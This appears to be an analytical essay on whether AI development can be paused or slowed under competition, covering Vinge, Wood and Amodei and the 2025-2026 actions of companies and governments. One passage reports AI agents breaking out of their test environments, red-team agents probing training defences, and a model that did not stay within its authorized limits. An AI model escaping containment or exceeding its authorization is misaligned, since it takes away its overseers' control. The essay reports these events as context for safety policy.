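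In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would race no matter what its rival did. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each country does best by copying the other if both believe the risk is 4% or more, so they mainly need a way to check on each other. A government that put the risk at 1% would still race. Vinge's conclusion therefore seems to depend on governments doubting the danger or being unable to verify a promise, rather than on competition alone.

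Yudkowsky argued in 2000 that banning a technology hands it to rogue states and terrorists. If the democracies had refused to develop nuclear weapons in the Second World War, he wrote, they might have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. This comparison is only partly right. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and it surrendered before the Americans had tested theirs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 using designs that spies had stolen from the American project, so building the weapon first also helped a rival build it. An AI company has the same problem if somebody can steal its finished model.

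Biological weapons are a better example for him. The United States renounced them in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, but the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme.

The historian Michael Bess doubts that people would keep postponing dangerous machines even if nobody cheated in this way. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) expects a messy series of small improvements to gradually blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, unless regulation is effective. A ban would have to draw that line somewhere, and each new system would probably look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

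Vinge qualified his argument by noting that small things trigger even the largest avalanche. He thought people were free to set the initial conditions in ways that make the result less hostile to them, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. He had hoped that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but he came to worry that enhanced people would form a "rather sinister elite" with evolved habits of deadly competition. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, now recommend enhancing human intelligence.

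If people can set the initial conditions, they need time to work out what those should be. A ban that failed after ten years would still have given them ten years, so Vinge's argument is much stronger against permanent prevention than against delay.

### Wood's case for acting early

Wood thinks regulation has a better record than its opponents admit. Besides cars, leaded petrol, CFCs and milk, Transpolitica cites the rules that protect savers from reckless banks. It also points out that nobody wants to let nuclear operators cut corners just because regulating them is hard. These cases show that governments can restrain profitable industries, but most of the restraint came after the harm:

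| Technology | When governments acted | What people could still put right |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | After decades of deaths on the roads | Later cars were safer |
| Leaded petrol | After decades of exposure | Exposure fell, but damage to children's brains remained |
| Milk | After many children had died of infections | New infections fell |
| CFCs | Partly on a forecast: the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
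| Banking | Mostly after crises | Economies recovered, though more crises followed |
| Nuclear power | Before operation, through licensing, with stricter rules after accidents | Operators could close plants, but some land stayed contaminated |

CFCs and nuclear power are the most useful precedents for AI because governments acted before the worst had happened. But chemists had a theory of how CFCs would affect ozone and could test it by measurement, while AI researchers have no agreed theory of what goals a superintelligence would have.

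Manufacturers also found substitutes for CFCs, which made CFCs cheaper to give up. Wood (2025), in *An audacious singularity analogy*, hopes for something similar in AI. He argues that people will switch to clean energy once it costs less than dirty energy, without being asked to make sacrifices. Developers might likewise switch to AI that lacks autonomy and a will of its own, if it could deliver the same cures and other benefits. He concedes that this makes the change look simpler than it is. One difficulty is that customers pay for AI agents because they act on their own, whereas pollution was never a reason to buy dirty energy.

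In a 2023 post, Wood accepts that trial and error is a good way to learn from local failures, which he calls "harm". He wants a different approach for failures that could cause global "ruin". Most of his examples of successful regulation involve local failures.

Wood wants safeguards built before AGI exists because he expects people to have less leverage afterwards. *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), a set of notes on his blog, extends this argument to the owners of AI. Once they no longer need other people's work, appeals to their morality may not achieve much, so society should restrain them while it still can.

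Regulators can give way to competitive pressure too. Elsewhere on dw2, Wood describes how Boeing rushed out its 737 Max airliner under pressure from Airbus. In his account, the American regulator approved the plane partly so that an American company wouldn't lose out to a foreign one. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Aviation is among the most carefully regulated industries, so this is a serious reason to doubt that a new AI regulator would resist the same argument.

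Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, also suggests that people who disagree about the risk should agree in advance on which warning signs would show that a catastrophe was near. *Artificial Canaries* proposes choosing such signs by having experts identify milestones and map how one leads to another. Agreeing in advance makes a warning harder to explain away, but people also need to agree on how they will respond. In 2017 the WannaCry program disabled as many as 300,000 computers in 150 countries, and Wood complains that politicians did little in response because they were preoccupied with other things.

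By August 2025 he no longer thought that governing AGI as it arrived should be the main priority. In a post on dw2, he called for a pause on any new AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world could be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. His principles on Transpolitica had already included halting development if developers didn't uphold the others, so this was less of a reversal than it seems. Another was to reject opacity, which would rule out today's large models if taken literally.

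Wood gave a pause about a two-in-three chance, while one reader put it at 1% and another called it impossible. He described his figure as a rough estimate and didn't derive it from anything. His precedent is the 1980s, when he thinks the fear of a nuclear winter helped to change attitudes in Washington and Moscow. He sets out five steps:

1. Make the danger so clear that it gets urgent public attention.
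2. Find the bottlenecks where governments can apply controls, such as the supply of advanced chips.
3. Set up independent monitoring and ways to shut systems down remotely.
4. Show that people can get the benefits of AI more safely this way than through a race.
5. Start with simple agreements among a few parties and build on them.

The second step is his best answer to the point about rogue states, because training a leading model takes a huge number of chips that few companies can make. But a limit on chips would get weaker over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 400 in five years. So a pause would also have to slow the research that makes training more efficient.

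Wood also makes an indirect proposal in *Removing the pressure to rush*, a February 2026 post. He argues that people tolerate more risk from AI when they think only superintelligence can cure ageing, so progress against ageing by other means might make them more patient. He is the part-time executive director of a foundation that is preparing to test eight treatments on middle-aged mice, hoping to at least double their remaining lifespan. He offers no evidence that success would change what AI companies do, and he is asking for donations. Still, the idea fits Bostrom's calculation, in which other treatments for ageing make a later launch more attractive.

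### Five policies

People who disagree about whether restraint is possible, and about what it would achieve, favour different policies:

| Policy | Who favours it | What it depends on | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Effective accelerationists; Yudkowsky in 2000 | Delay does more harm than haste | People rush into a mistake they can't correct |
| Steer | Wood in 2022 | Rules and better designs can keep up with AI | AGI arrives before the safeguards |
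| Slow down | Amodei | A little more time makes AI much safer | The time runs out before the problem is solved |
| Halt | MIRI; Wood since 2025, for systems that could lead to AGI | Governments can enforce a halt | Less careful developers carry on in secret |
| Build resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor | Society can recover from any failure | A failure destroys the ability to recover |

The claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is, by itself, a poor argument for building it faster. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it takes its time and a 20% chance if it hurries, while its rival has a 15% chance. Hurrying to beat the rival would then be more dangerous than letting the rival win. Hurrying makes sense only if it adds less risk than the difference between the rival's risk and the careful developer's risk when it takes its time.

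Resilience means preparing society to absorb failures, for example by repairing weak software before attackers find it. It doesn't require any company or country to hold back, so the competition argument doesn't apply to it, and supporters of all four other policies could also want it. The main disagreement in late 2026 was whether slowing down would be enough.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people could change the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps: employee-like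 access for outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, rather than being fixed. Singularitarians need this premise. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

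In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

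Amodei's figures support part of this criticism. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead, so even his more modest plan seems to work only if China slows down too, or falls further behind because of the export controls he supports.

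### What the companies did

The first pressure came from outside the industry, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Signing required little and bound nobody, so the statement is evidence that the signatories were concerned, but not that anyone slowed development. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was more awkward for the industry because it came from employees of leading AI companies, whose work those companies need.

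The clearest support for the competition argument is a change in Anthropic's policy. The company had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

But Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and so probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If that is right, Anthropic gave up more in this delay, after weakening its pledge, than in any delay it announced later.

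OpenAI paused training twice after its agents had broken out of their test environments. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

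During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline training environments and the agents' attempts to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on October 1. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found other weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

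Only OpenAI lost time to these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, while OpenAI's training was still suspended. OpenAI still finished its repairs, so a company can evidently stop for a week or two to fix a specific fault despite competition. A pause of several years to solve alignment would be much harder to sustain.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests. Giving up the planned sale of a finished product went further than a short training pause. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the release, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

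On September 12, after Amodei's first essay, the leaders of rival companies briefly seemed ready to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

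Altman did agree to match one of Anthropic's commitments, to admit outside evaluators, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators don't slow any company down by themselves, but they could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises. The example of the two countries suggests that this knowledge matters a great deal.

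On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. But the blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October, before its shares began trading, about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. The delay may still prove expensive, but investors didn't seem to think so. The blog notes that current products kept shipping and that the shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them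 that day anyway.

Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If a new model came every four months and the wait added its full length to the cycle, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 11%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it by 49% to 74%. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep using older models. The difference between the two waits gives some idea of how much more restraint Amodei thinks a company can exercise when its rivals face the same rule.

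There was little sign of rivals copying the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which scorns Amodei's plan, reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October. The releases show how quickly a competitor was moving while Anthropic waited, but they all came before Amodei announced the delay, so they aren't evidence that Google refused to follow it.

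### What governments did

A law can solve part of the competition problem because it puts the same burden on all rivals. The European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws mostly concern disclosure and risk management, so they don't test whether a government can make companies slow down.

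Governments have also backed away from restricting AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His remark is a plain statement of the competition argument, and his government would have to enforce any American slowdown.

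Days later he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary and reports the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

Other countries tried to bring in more participants in November with the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and it was unclear who would enforce the promises. The companies that signed therefore took on duties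 that some of their strongest rivals avoided, and Vinge would expect restraint to fail in that situation.

The White House accord covers more of the leading American companies, and the administration has begun setting deadlines for it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a December meeting the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. If all six comply, none will fall behind the others by doing so. But the accord has no legal penalty for a company that doesn't comply, and it doesn't require any company to develop AI more slowly.
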